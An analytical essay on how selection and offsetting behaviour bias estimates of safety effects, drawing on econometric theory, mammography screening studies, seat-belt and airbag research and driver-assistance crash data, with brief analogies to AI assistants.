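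Two policies can also produce the same adoption rate but different amounts of harm. Suppose one policy raises adoption from 25% to 50% everywhere, and another raises it to 75% in half the country and leaves the other half at 25%. National adoption ends at 50% under both. The first policy leaves total harm unchanged. The second brings in people at ranks 0.25 to 0.75, for whom the average effect is −1 harm per 1,000, and so prevents 0.25 harms per 1,000 people nationally. Heckman and Vytlacil call the mean effect per person brought in by a change of policy the policy-relevant treatment effect. Analysts calculate it by weighting the marginal effect at each rank by how many people the policy brings in at that rank.

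Heckman and Vytlacil conclude that two economists with the same data and different valid instruments will generally estimate different effects. For a particular policy question, an estimate from a valid instrument can even be further from the truth than one from a simple regression that ignores selection. It makes sense to speak of "the" effect of a treatment only when the marginal effect is the same at every rank.

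Their calculation also relies on what they call policy invariance, meaning that a policy changes who uses the tool but not the effect at each rank. The effect must not depend on how many other people use the tool, which is also one of Degtiar and Rose's conditions.

### Who gets a mammogram

Two studies of mammograms show how selection works with real people. A mammogram can find a cancer early enough to save a life, but it can also find one that would never have caused symptoms. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it puts the patient through unnecessary surgery or chemotherapy. American guidelines from 2009 left the choice of screening to women in their forties and their doctors. Kowalski (2018), in *Behavior within a Clinical Trial and Implications for Mammography Guidelines*, asked whether the women who choose screening under such guidelines are the ones who benefit from it.

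Kowalski used data from a Canadian trial that enrolled about 90,000 women between 1980 and 1985 and recorded who actually had mammograms in both arms. Her 2019 slides on an earlier version of the analysis reported that 19% of women in the control arm and 95% in the intervention arm had mammograms. By those figures, about 19% of the women were always-takers, 5% were never-takers and 76% were compliers.

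The ratio formula gives the effect on compliers. Twenty years after enrolment, 58 in 10,000 compliers had received a diagnosis they would never have needed. The formula cannot give the effect on always-takers, because they had mammograms in both arms, which leaves no unscreened always-takers for comparison. Kowalski therefore looked first at how health varied with willingness to be screened, and found that more willing women had less breast cancer, had lower long-run mortality and smoked less. She then assumed that this pattern continues to the most willing group, the always-takers, which gives a lower bound on their overdiagnosis. It affected at least 206 in 10,000 always-takers, more than 3.5 times the figure for compliers, and made up at least 36% of the cancers found in always-takers, against 14% in compliers.

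So the women most eager for the test were the healthiest and the most likely to suffer this harm. One explanation Kowalski considers is that wealthier people are tested more often and with more sensitive tests, and have more biopsies when a test finds something.

The trial is controversial. According to *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, witnesses have confirmed that staff at some sites steered women with symptoms into the mammography arm. If so, that arm contained extra cancers from the start, and the estimates of overdiagnosis are probably too high. *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* notes that researchers also divide the excess cancers by different totals and get very different percentages. Kowalski's counts per 10,000 women avoid the problem of different totals, but steering would still affect them. The estimated effects on deaths from all causes were too imprecise to distinguish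 from zero or from each other.

In *Screening and Selection* (2020), Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues studied American women around age 40, when many medical bodies recommended starting mammograms. In the insurance records of 3.7 million women, the share screened in a year rose from 8.9% at age 39 to 35.2% at 41. Between the same ages, the share of mammograms that found a cancer fell from 0.84% to 0.56%. If the rate stayed at 0.84% among women who would have been screened anyway, it was about 0.47% among the newcomers. In a national cancer registry, the share of detected tumours still confined to where they began rose from 11.6% to 17.9%.

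Insurance records cannot show undiagnosed cancers in women who skip screening, so Einav and colleagues estimated them by adding a clinical model of how breast tumours appear and grow. They then simulated raising the recommended starting age from 40 to 45, varying which women respond to the advice while keeping the number of mammograms at each age the same.

| Who responds to the advice | Extra deaths by age 50, per 100,000 women, if the advice starts at 45 | Cost per life saved by starting at 40 |
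|---|---|---|
| The women who in fact respond | 5 | $6.3 million |
| A random sample of women | 18 | $1.9 million |
| Women like those who seek screening unprompted | 45 | $0.86 million |

The middle row corresponds to using the average effect from a trial in which everyone complies. It overstates the number of lives saved by starting earlier by more than a factor of three, because the women who respond to the advice rarely have invasive cancer. Einav and colleagues tell readers to put little or no weight on the exact cost per life, which depends heavily on the clinical model. The estimate of 5 deaths is also imprecise, with a standard error of 3. The pattern across the rows persisted when they varied the model.

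In both studies, the women who respond to encouragement are healthier than those who never get screened. Einav and colleagues find that women who get screened unprompted have more cancer than average, and therefore more to gain, while Kowalski finds them healthier and more often overdiagnosed. Part of the difference may come from Kowalski's sample, which excluded women with a family history of breast cancer or some other reason to know that their risk was high. Those women have the most reason to get screened.

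A mammogram cannot save a woman who has no cancer, so selecting women by risk also selects them by how much they can benefit. With an AI assistant, risk and benefit may be less closely linked, or the users at higher risk may benefit less. The choice of group changes the estimates by a factor of three or more, but it turns a benefit into a harm only in the invented example, not in either study.

### How advice changes who follows it

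Reluctance can change, and the ranking with it, when people hear that something is good for them. In *Health Recommendations and Selection in Health Behaviors* (2020), Oster used individual survey data and published results to compare the kinds of people who took vitamin supplements or followed diets as the reputations of those supplements and diets rose and fell. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, a business school, people who took vitamin E differed most from others in education, income, exercise and diet during the years when experts thought it beneficial. These differences were much smaller at other times, including after 2004, when findings linked the supplement to higher mortality.

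In a hypothetical population, half the people are careful about their health and have 10 deaths per 1,000, while the other half have 20. A vitamin has no effect on health, and at first 10% of each half takes it, so takers and non-takers both have 15 deaths per 1,000. Then a study links the vitamin to good health, and use rises to 40% among careful people but stays at 10% among the rest. Takers now have 12 deaths per 1,000 and non-takers have 16. The vitamin seems to prevent a quarter of deaths, which appears to confirm the study and may persuade more of the careful people to take it.

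Oster finds in real data that the estimated link between a behaviour and health strengthens and weakens along with recommendations for that behaviour. Oster also shows that adjusting for the traits in the data does not remove the selection bias. An AI assistant with a reputation for safety could attract careful users in the same way, and its record among users would then improve even if the model stayed the same. If careful people also responded differently to the assistant, its effect on adopters would change as well.

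### Whether people choose by expected gain

Heckman and Vytlacil cite evidence from schooling, job training and migration that people take part in programmes partly according to how much they will benefit, although most of this evidence rests on specific assumptions about the shape of the data. People know a good deal about these choices. Students have years of grades to go on, and migrants can ask relatives what a job abroad pays. The high cancer rate among women who seek a mammogram before 40 may also reflect private knowledge of their own risk.

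The assumption is weaker when people misjudge the harm. Kowalski notes that many women believe every breast cancer starts small and curable, then inevitably grows and kills. Anyone who believes this has no reason to worry about overdiagnosis. Women don't learn otherwise from experience, because almost all who are diagnosed have treatment and never find out whether their cancer would have caused symptoms without it. Even when the treatment was unnecessary, it looks to the woman as though the mammogram saved her life.

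Chatbot users may have the same difficulty, because someone who feels better after every conversation cannot know how the past year would have gone without it. People who use AI at work also often misjudge their own ability. If a tool's benefits are immediate and its harms are slow or hard to trace, the people who expect to gain most may include many of those it harms.

An analyst cannot tell from data on harm alone whether a user misjudged a risk or accepted it for the sake of something else. In the 3 − 8u example, the keenest users might know that the tool is bad for them but value its company more. A clear warning would help separate the two cases, since it would give only the people who had misjudged the risk a reason to stop. The distinction matters for policy because a warning is of little use to people who already know the risk.

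When the harm falls on others, a person can judge their own gain perfectly and still make the population less safe by adopting a tool. A fraudster who adopts a writing assistant because it will earn him more money is behaving as Roy's model predicts. He does not count his victims' losses, and the fraudsters who profit most from the tool may also cause the largest losses.

The marginal treatment effect is still useful. The ranking requires only that people differ in how readily they adopt, whatever their reasons, and an analyst can estimate the effect on harm at a given rank even if everyone at that rank is mistaken. But the forecast that adopters do better than average fails. Without it, the theory implies only that the effect on adopters may differ from the average effect, not in which direction.

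### Going beyond the data

The marginal effect is also hard to measure across its whole range. Heckman and Vytlacil show that data identify it only at ranks where something has moved people in or out of the treatment. An experiment that raises adoption from 25% to 50% provides data only on the quarter of the population whose adoption it changes. Analysts who want the average effect for the whole population must estimate the rest, often by linear extrapolation.

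Suppose an analyst has results from two offers. The first raises adoption from 25% to 35%, with a local effect of +0.6 harms per 1,000 people, and the second raises it from 35% to 50%, with a local effect of −0.4. The analyst fits a straight line, 3 − 8u, through both points and forecasts that full adoption would prevent 1 harm per 1,000 people. But the true effect could follow that line up to 50% adoption (u = 0.5), where it is −1, and then stay at −1 for everyone more reluctant. Full adoption would then have no net effect. Both curves fit the two experiments perfectly, so larger samples of the same people would not distinguish them.

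Huber and Lee (2026), in *Informative Local Average Treatment Effects Using Propensity Scores*, explain when a complier effect extends to the whole population. Among people with the same recorded traits, the effect must not vary with the unrecorded characteristics that make some of them more reluctant to take up the treatment. They derive a joint test of this assumption and a second one, that traits left out of the comparison do not change the effect. If an analyst has good grounds for one assumption, a failed test is evidence against the other.

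They also warn against the common shortcut of comparing complier effects between, say, richer and poorer groups and crediting the difference to income, because the compliers in one group may be more reluctant than those in the other. Holding reluctance constant, Huber and Lee find that an American job-training programme raised weekly earnings at age 20. The estimates for younger participants are closer to zero, but too imprecise to show how the effect changes with age.

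Another response to missing ranks is to report a range. Levis, Bonvini and colleagues (2025), in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*, observe that researchers can use an instrument to bound the average effect without making strong, untestable assumptions. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl proved the tightest possible bounds for a yes-or-no outcome in a randomised trial where some people ignore their assignment. Levis and colleagues extend the approach to observational data, using people's recorded traits.

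For rare harms, bounds with no further assumptions are nearly useless. In the experiment that moves adoption from 25% to 50%, half the population never uses the tool. There is no data on how the tool would affect these people, and it might harm every one of them if they used it, so the upper bound is close to 500 extra harms per 1,000 people.

Modest assumptions narrow the range considerably. Suppose experts agree that the effect at any rank lies between −5 and +3. The compliers, a quarter of the population, have a measured effect of zero, so the average effect must lie between −3.75 and +2.25. Suppose also that more reluctant people never do worse with the tool than keener people. Since the compliers average zero, the effect must be at least zero for current users and at most zero for people who still refuse. The average effect then lies between −2.5 and +0.75, and the effect on current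 users between 0 and +3.

The analyst can say that the tool does not, on average, protect the people using it now, but still cannot say whether it would protect the population if everyone used it. Similarly, Kowalski's figure of at least 206 in 10,000 does not give the exact effect on the most eager women, but it shows, if her assumptions hold, that this effect is worse than the effect on compliers.

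## The case that changed behaviour matters more than who adopts

Heckman and Vytlacil's method assumes that a policy can change who uses a tool but not the tool's effect on each person. Economists who expect offsetting behaviour doubt that assumption. If they are right, a device that works perfectly in a test could do little good in ordinary life, whoever adopts it. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) lists some everyday predictions of this view. Parents will leave hard-to-open childproof caps off medicine bottles and will watch an infant less closely in a bath seat meant to prevent drowning. Most of the evidence on offsetting behaviour comes from cars.

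### Peltzman on car safety rules

The first American car safety regulations, in 1966, required seat belts and other devices in all new vehicles. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without them. In 1975 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules. The result he put forward most confidently, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

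In Peltzman's theory, drivers weigh the time saved by driving faster against the higher risk of a crash. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, who then has less reason to drive slowly. If he was right, crashes should have become more frequent but less deadly for people inside the car, while people outside it fared worse. His yearly figures showed this pattern, with some occupants' lives saved but more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he was more cautious about behaviour itself, calling the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

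Critics attacked Peltzman's statistics. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which includes Peltzman's reply, Joksch rebuilt the equations for deaths over time and found them unstable. This is a serious fault because Peltzman's conclusion relied on using such equations to predict deaths without the rules. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) objected to how Peltzman grouped deaths. Peltzman counted motorcyclists as people outside the car, so a rise in motorcycling can look like a rise in reckless driving. Once Robertson allowed for motorcycles and dropped some of Peltzman's indirect measures, regulation appeared to have reduced deaths.

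Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work". In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he says that his critics accept the basic theory and argue only about the size of the response. He overstates their agreement, since Robertson found no evidence of riskier driving.

Later researchers had better data because American states made seat belts compulsory at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing belts reduces deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated. They found no significant sign of riskier driving in the deaths of people outside cars. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, added 22 years of data. They found that stricter laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt,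 reduce deaths among vehicle occupants by 5% to 9%.

### What crash tests leave out

*Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) makes the strongest recent case against controlled tests. Nobody in a crash test stands to lose life or money, so the test cannot show how drivers trade safety for speed. Studies based on police accident reports include only people who crashed, so they cannot show whether a device changes how often people crash.

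As evidence, Maheshri and Winston compare estimates of how much seat belts reduce deaths. The estimates are about 40% to 60% in crash tests and accident reports, but about 10% in studies of state laws. Maheshri and Winston attribute the gap to how people behave and which people crash.

Much of the gap may exist simply because the higher figures describe what a belt does for a person who wears it, while a law changes the habits of only some drivers. Suppose belts reduce a wearer's risk of death by 45% and a law raises their use from 60% to 70%. If everyone has the same risk without a belt and drives as before, deaths fall by about 6%, which is within the range that Anderson and colleagues found. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies measure different things but say this cannot explain the contrast. However, it can explain most of the gap for the estimates of what laws do. Cohen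 and Einav's result is harder to explain this way because they estimated the effect of belt use itself. But they found no significant change in driving, so part of the shortfall may come from the kind of people who wear a belt only when the law requires it.

Kahane, reviewing evaluations by America's road safety agency, reports that the effectiveness of seat belts and frontal airbags has stayed quite stable over time. This does not rule out offsetting behaviour, because a belt can save the same share of people in crashes while its wearers crash more often. Kahane makes the related point that the number of lives a device saves also depends on how often people crash.

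The criticism applies more to tests without real stakes than to random assignment. If researchers gave airbags to a random half of drivers and followed them for years, the measured effect would include any change in how they drove. A benchmark for an AI assistant is closer to a crash test. It can measure how often the assistant is wrong, but not whether users stop checking its answers or, with a companion chatbot, spend less time with other people.

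### Choosing care and technology together

If drivers with a device have more accidents, they may have become careless, or the device may have attracted careless drivers. Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, model both possibilities together. They distinguish devices that reduce the loss from an accident, such as airbags, from devices that reduce the chance of one, such as better brakes or lane-departure warnings. Let p be a driver's care, θ the quality of the brakes and λ the quality of the airbags. Each driver chooses all three to minimise

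> D(p, θ) × L(λ) + (1 + τ) × c(p) + price of brakes + price of airbags

Here D is the chance of an accident, L is the driver's own loss if one happens, and c(p) is the time and effort that care requires. Drivers who find care more burdensome have a higher τ. In a second version of the model, the burden is the same for everyone, but some drivers have more to lose, so their L is larger. The formula omits harm to other people because the drivers in the model ignore it.

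Suppose first that the law fixes the devices, so drivers choose only how much care to take. They add care until a little more would cost as much as it saves:

> (1 + τ) × c′(p) = −D_p × L

The left side is the cost of a little more care. The −D_p on the right is the resulting fall in the chance of an accident. A better airbag makes L smaller, so care saves the driver less, and the driver always takes less care.

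Better brakes can lead drivers to take less care or more. If the brakes let a driver stop in time at a higher speed, slowing down prevents fewer accidents than it used to, so the brakes substitute for care and the driver takes less. If they help mainly drivers who spot a hazard early, paying attention prevents more accidents than before, so the brakes complement care and the driver takes more. Accidents can fall even when brakes substitute for care, as long as the lost care does not cancel the whole benefit.

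An invented example shows how an airbag could change behaviour. Suppose a driver can take care or hurry. The chance of an accident in a year is 2% with care and 4% in a hurry. An accident costs the driver $10,000, and taking care costs $150 worth of time. The expected cost is $200 + $150 = $350 with care and $400 in a hurry, so the driver takes care. An airbag that halves the cost of an accident lowers these totals to $250 with care and $200 in a hurry, so the driver starts to hurry.

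The accident rate has doubled. The driver has saved $150 worth of time, and their own expected loss from accidents is still $200 a year. If each accident also costs other people $10,000, those people's expected loss has risen from $200 to $400. This matches Peltzman's account of who gained and who lost.

### Who buys the device

A second driver, for whom care costs $300, hurries with or without an airbag. The airbag is worth $150 a year to the careful driver and $200 to the hurried one, who has more accidents. If it costs $175 a year, only the hurried driver buys it. Economists call it adverse recruitment when a safety device attracts people who were already at higher risk. The buyer's accident rate is 4% and the other driver's is 2%, but the airbag did not cause the difference. If the airbag costs $125, both buy it, and the careful driver starts to hurry.

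The reverse can happen when drivers differ in how much they would lose in an accident. Suppose taking care costs two drivers $250 each, but an accident would cost the first $10,000 and the second $30,000. The first hurries and the second takes care. An airbag that halves the loss is worth $200 to the first and $300 to the second. At a price of $250, only the careful driver buys it, and she still takes care afterwards. This is advantageous recruitment, in which the device attracts people at lower risk.

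Advantageous recruitment can also hide offsetting behaviour. Suppose a better airbag prevents three-quarters of the loss and costs $400. Again only the careful driver buys it, but this time the buyer is better off hurrying. Both drivers now have a 4% accident rate, so an analyst who compared them would find no difference, even though the airbag had doubled its buyer's rate.

The next table gives the general results of Hoy and colleagues' model when drivers choose one kind of device and the other kind is fixed.

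| Drivers differ in | Airbags | Brakes that substitute for care | Brakes that complement care |
|---|---|---|---|
| How costly care is | Less careful drivers buy better ones | Less careful drivers buy better ones | More careful drivers buy better ones |
| How much they stand to lose | Could go either way | Could go either way | More careful drivers buy better ones |

One proposition in the paper swaps the two brake results in the first row, but the underlying equation gives them as shown here. When drivers choose both kinds of device at once, most of the results become ambiguous and can be settled only with data. The model also assumes that drivers know what each device does, since someone who doesn't know the car has a better airbag has no reason to drive differently.

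### Airbags and antilock brakes in America

After carmakers introduced driver's airbags, an insurance index of injury claims rose. Drivers of cars with airbags were also more likely to be at fault in fatal multi-vehicle collisions. Harless and Hoffer (2003), in *Testing for Offsetting Behavior and Adverse Recruitment Among Drivers of Airbag-Equipped Vehicles*, point out that both findings could be explained by either offsetting behaviour (drivers taking more risks because they have an airbag) or adverse recruitment (riskier drivers choosing cars with airbags). To tell them apart, they used data on fatal accidents that included each driver's previous record, as evidence of what kind of driver had the airbag, and the actions that contributed to the accident, as evidence of how that person drove with it.

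According to Winston and colleagues, Harless and Hoffer also questioned whether the rise in claims came from including cars used for daily rental. People who rent a car for a day usually haven't chosen it for its airbag. Hoy and colleagues mention a different bias in fatal-accident data. Airbags save some occupants, so a crash that would otherwise have been fatal may never enter the data.

Winston and colleagues avoided that bias by including drivers who had no accident. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to state accident records for 1992 to 1996, when airbags and antilock brakes were spreading. During those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. The researchers estimated device choice and accident risk together, using insurance discounts and whether the driver had owned another car with the same device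 as instruments for the choice.

The buyers seemed to be cautious people. Married drivers were more likely to have both devices, and those with some college education were more likely to have airbags. Drivers whom insurers consider risky, such as young men and people with traffic violations, were no more likely than others to buy the devices. Yet neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues conclude that the devices attracted safer drivers, who then offset the added safety by driving more aggressively. They cite as independent evidence a report that taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely.

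The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. Before weighting, only 16 accidents in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. Airbags reduced the chance of such an accident by an estimated 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 30%. Winston and colleagues infer considerable offsetting because government engineers had predicted a fall of up to 40%. But elsewhere in the paper they give the engineers' prediction as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. If 20% is the right benchmark for injuries, the estimated effect matches the prediction.

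Their instruments are also questionable. A driver who owned an earlier car with airbags may simply be cautious, and caution affects accidents directly. Maheshri and Winston, two of the same researchers, wrote twenty years later that drivers' temperament compromises nearly every candidate instrument in research on individual accidents. They still cite the 2006 study as evidence of offsetting, though their argument weakens that evidence.

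### Following drivers who changed cars

Hoy and colleagues had far more data, from an institute that collects insurance records in Taiwan. Their 2.4 million observations cover private cars of the four leading brands in 2011 and 2012. The researchers counted a car as having good airbags if it had them in both the front and the back, and good brakes if it had antilock brakes, traction control and stability control.

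They measured accidents by compulsory insurance claims for injury or death to a third party. About 1% of drivers had such a claim in a year. These claims are a good measure for studying airbags because an airbag does nothing for a pedestrian or the people in another car, so it can change the number of claims only by changing how people drive.

Drivers of cars with good airbags or good brakes had fewer claims than other drivers, even after adjustment for age, sex and past driving record. For airbags, this suggests that safer drivers were more likely to have them, and that this outweighed any extra risks drivers took because they felt protected. The airbag result might also reflect wealth, which couldn't be adjusted for because the data don't include incomes.

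To isolate behaviour, Hoy and colleagues then followed 17,002 people who changed cars between the two years. Comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of any constant differences in temperament between people. The table shows the main results.

| Change of car | Estimated link with a rise in claims | Estimated link with a fall in claims |
|---|---|---|
| To better airbags | 0.11 (p = 0.81) | 0.45 (p = 0.13) |
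| To worse airbags | −1.05 (p = 0.04) | −0.49 (p = 0.30) |
| To better brakes | 0.00 (p = 0.99) | 0.43 (p = 0.08) |
| To worse brakes | −0.04 (p = 0.87) | −0.02 (p = 0.95) |

The numbers are logistic regression coefficients, and a negative one means that the change in claims was less likely. The coefficient of −1.05 means that people who moved to worse airbags had about 65% lower odds of a rise in claims. Hoy and colleagues interpret this as offsetting behaviour in reverse, with less protected drivers taking more care.

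That interpretation is weak. Only about 930 people moved to worse airbags, and only 1.2% of all the car-changers had a rise in claims. At that rate about 11 of the 930 would have had one, so the result depends on the difference between 11 people and a handful. If these drivers had become more careful, falls in claims should also have become more common among them, but the estimate is that they became less common. People who have few accidents in either year would show few rises and few falls, which is the pattern in the table. And drivers who moved to *better* airbags showed no clear rise in claims.

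The result for brakes is more encouraging. Moving to better brakes was associated with a fall in claims, and the association is slightly stronger (0.49, p = 0.04) for the amount claimed. If drivers took less care with better brakes, the change was too small to cancel the benefit.

The people Hoy and colleagues could follow were also unusual. About 8% of car owners in Taiwan buy a car each year, but the 17,002 are only 1.9% of the people present in both years. Many buyers switch to an insurer that the dealer recommends and drop out of the data. The comparison also assumes that nothing else about a driver changed. Someone who buys a safer car because a baby is due may start driving more carefully for the same reason.

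### Why the cause matters for policy

If a device attracts people who were already prone to accidents, their high accident rate is no argument against it. They would crash at least as often without the device, and they may be the people it helps most. But if the device made them careless, the accident rate counts against it, especially when other people are hurt.

Hoy and colleagues apply this to taxes and subsidies. In their model, airbags make drivers less careful and don't protect anyone outside the car, so there is a case for taxing them. Better brakes warrant a subsidy if they reduce accidents even after drivers adjust, but a tax if drivers adjust so much that accidents rise. A regulator can't tell which case applies by comparing buyers with non-buyers, because recruitment can hide either effect.

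In the first invented example, with the airbag at $125, the careful driver gains $25 a year by buying it and hurrying, which costs other people $200. A tax of $50 would raise the price to $175. The careful driver would then skip the airbag and keep driving carefully, while the hurried driver would still buy it. A ban would protect other people just as well, but it would also take the airbag away from the hurried driver, whose purchase harms nobody else.

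Offsetting is less of a problem when the harm falls only on the user. Winston and colleagues stress that a driver who arrives sooner, with the same risk of injury as before, has still gained something. This defence holds only if users judge their protection correctly, and it doesn't cover harm to others. A doctor who checks diagnoses less carefully because an AI assistant usually catches mistakes would save time, but patients would be harmed by the mistakes it missed.

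## Driver assistance: separating the driver from the system

Researchers have studied selection more directly in driver assistance than in any other AI product. The software monitors the road with cameras or radar and comes in two forms. Crash-avoidance systems act only when something goes wrong, by sounding a warning, braking or steering the car back into its lane. Partial automation steers and controls speed continuously, but only after the driver switches it on, and the driver must keep watching the road.

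Comparing crash rates in cars with and without these systems mixes the effect of the system with the effects of other differences between the cars. Cars with driver assistance are usually newer and more expensive. Their owners may be older, richer or more cautious, and may drive more on highways. Cicchino's *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. A mile on an interstate was therefore about a third as likely to involve a crash as a mile elsewhere. If people used a system mainly on interstates, their crash rate while using it would look low even if the system had no effect on safety.

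### Comparing trims of the same car

In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) avoid many of these problems by comparing versions of the same model. They collected data on every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018, including those that never crashed, and linked these records to the state's police accident reports. They used each car's identification number to work out its trim, the version the buyer chose, such as basic or luxury. Carmakers added driver assistance to different trims in different years. The top trim of the Acura MDX got it in the 2015 model year and the middle trim in 2018, while the lowest trim did not have it during the study. The package could include emergency braking, lane-departure warnings, blind-spot protection and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. All of these except cruise control usually work without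 the driver switching them on.

The researchers estimated this equation:

> A = exp(βS + λ₁ + λ₂ + ε)

A is the number of accidents in a calendar year among cars of one model, model year and trim. S is 1 if driver assistance was standard or optional on that version, and 0 otherwise. λ₁ is a separate constant for each trim of each model in each calendar year, which accounts for whatever is always different about the people who buy that trim. λ₂ is a separate constant for each model and model year in each calendar year, which accounts for whatever all trims of that model year share, such as a redesign. ε is everything else. This is a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, and exp(β) is the ratio of accidents with driver assistance to accidents without it.

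Some invented numbers show how the method works. Suppose these were the accidents in 2017 per 1,000 Acuras of each kind:

| | Middle trim | Top trim |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models (neither trim has assistance) | 50 | 40 |
| 2016 models (only the top trim has it) | 45 | 31 |

In the 2014 models, when neither trim had assistance, drivers of the top trim had 20% fewer accidents than drivers of the middle trim. In the 2016 models, the top trim had 31% fewer, with 31 accidents compared with 45 for the middle trim. Without the system, the 2016 top trim would have had about 0.8 × 45 = 36 accidents, so the system prevented about 14% of them.

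The actual estimates were:

| Type of accident | Ratio with assistance to without | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All, one vehicle | 0.86 | 14% fewer |
| All, several vehicles | 0.89 | 11% fewer |
| Fatal, one vehicle | 0.68 | 32% fewer |
| Fatal, several vehicles | 0.99 | 1% fewer |

The first three results are statistically significant, although the true reduction in fatal single-vehicle accidents could be anywhere from about 5% to about 50%. For fatal multi-vehicle accidents, the range runs from 22% fewer to 28% more, so the study cannot show whether the systems helped. Maheshri and colleagues suggest that a car with driver assistance can avoid hitting others but can do little to avoid being hit.

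Fewer accidents could also be the result of people driving less. To check, the researchers used odometer readings from emissions tests in the 14 largest counties. They found no significant change in miles driven and could rule out a fall of more than 4%.

The effect on the whole state was much smaller because about 85% of registered vehicles still lacked the systems at the end of the period. Maheshri and colleagues estimate that the spread of these systems reduced road deaths in Texas by 1.9% between 2010 and 2018. Deaths still rose by 19.5%, mostly because Texans drove about 20% more miles.

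### Whether buyers chose the trim for its safety

The method requires that people who bought a top trim once it had driver assistance were similar to people who bought that trim in other model years. Buyers of top trims can still drive differently from everyone else. If the new systems attracted unusually careful drivers, the estimated effect of the systems would include the effect of the drivers' caution.

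Maheshri and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because trims differ in dozens of ways, many related to comfort or looks. Someone who wants leather seats gets emergency braking too. The researchers tested the assumption with marketing data on more than 200,000 vehicle owners. When driver assistance arrived, the buyers of a trim became slightly more likely to be male, married, educated and keen on new technology. Their age, income and household size stayed about the same. Nearly all the changes were below 5%. The exception was the share of Black buyers, which changed by almost 20%. The researchers doubt that this reflects safety preferences because no other trait shifted with it.

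Maheshri and colleagues also compared drivers' crash histories. Before either group switched, early and later adopters had similar crash rates that followed roughly parallel trends. If the safest drivers had been the first to buy the systems, early adopters should have had fewer crashes. Drivers who never switched had somewhat more crashes than those who did, a difference the researchers attribute to the systems. But the systems can explain the difference only after the others had switched. An earlier difference would suggest that safer drivers were more likely to switch.

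Only a great deal of selection could produce the whole result. Suppose driver assistance did nothing to prevent crashes but attracted new buyers who crashed half as often as a trim's usual buyers. These newcomers would have to make up 28% of the trim's buyers to lower its accident rate by 14%. Yet the researchers found no increase in the share of buyers choosing higher trims when the systems arrived, so the newcomers would have had to replace a similar number of departing buyers. The household data show no such turnover.

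A *fall* in the share would cause a different problem. The equation counts accidents but has no term for the number of cars of each kind on the road. If a trim sold less well after it gained driver assistance, perhaps because its price rose, it would have fewer accidents just because fewer of those cars were on the road. The study reports that the share of higher trims did not rise, but gives less information about whether it fell.

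Selection on effect is harder to check. Maheshri and colleagues found that the systems' effect on accidents varied little by vehicle size, price or the carmaker's nationality, although the systems seemed to work better in lighter vehicles. The effect also varied little with speed, road type, weather or time of day. These results suggest little selection on effect, but a car's price and the weather are only rough substitutes for the driver's traits. The estimates for fatal accidents are too imprecise to show much.

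The estimate already includes the effects of any change in how people drive, such as any extra accidents because drivers with emergency braking looked at their phones more. The clear net benefit is notable because two of the three researchers had earlier concluded that drivers offset the benefits of airbags and antilock brakes. The researchers cannot say how large the benefit would have been if nobody had changed their behaviour.

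The study also measures the effect of making driver assistance available. Where it was optional, the researchers did not know which buyers paid for it. They argue that most did, since a buyer who did not want it could have chosen a cheaper trim. If some did not, the estimate understates the effect on cars that had the systems. Cars without assistance are also safer when the cars around them brake in time, which biases the estimate in the same direction.

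These findings are good evidence that selection plays only a small role when safety systems come bundled with other features and work by default. This matters for a coming American rule that requires emergency braking on all new passenger cars and light trucks from the 2030 model year, because new-car buyers will no longer choose whether to have it and regulators need the average effect for all of them. The Texas estimate is a reasonable starting point, but it covers a whole package of older systems, and no emergency braking system on sale when the researchers wrote met the new standard.

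### When the driver decides when to use it

People who buy a car with partial automation still decide on every trip whether to switch the system on. Cicchino cites a trial of one Volvo system in which individual drivers used it for between 0.2% and 65% of their highway miles. In 28% of General Motors vehicles with a system called Super Cruise, drivers never used it. Drivers also tend to use these systems less on sharp curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road.

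Cicchino tested whether partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that emergency braking and lane-keeping already prevent. She used police reports from 17 states on the Nissan Rogue and various BMW models, and estimated miles driven from odometer readings. The analysis adjusted for driver age and sex, state, and model year. Its most useful feature is a comparison with roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers rarely use partial automation and parts of it often do not work. The table compares cars with partial automation to cars that had only the relevant crash-avoidance system. A ratio below 1 means fewer crashes, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

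| | Highways | Slow roads |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the car in front | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Nissans with partial automation had a quarter fewer of these crashes on highways, but they also crashed less on slow roads, where the system was probably off. Something other than the system must therefore explain at least part of the difference. These cars may have had better headlights, since their advantage in lane-departure crashes was largest in the dark. People who chose the optional system may also have had different driving habits.

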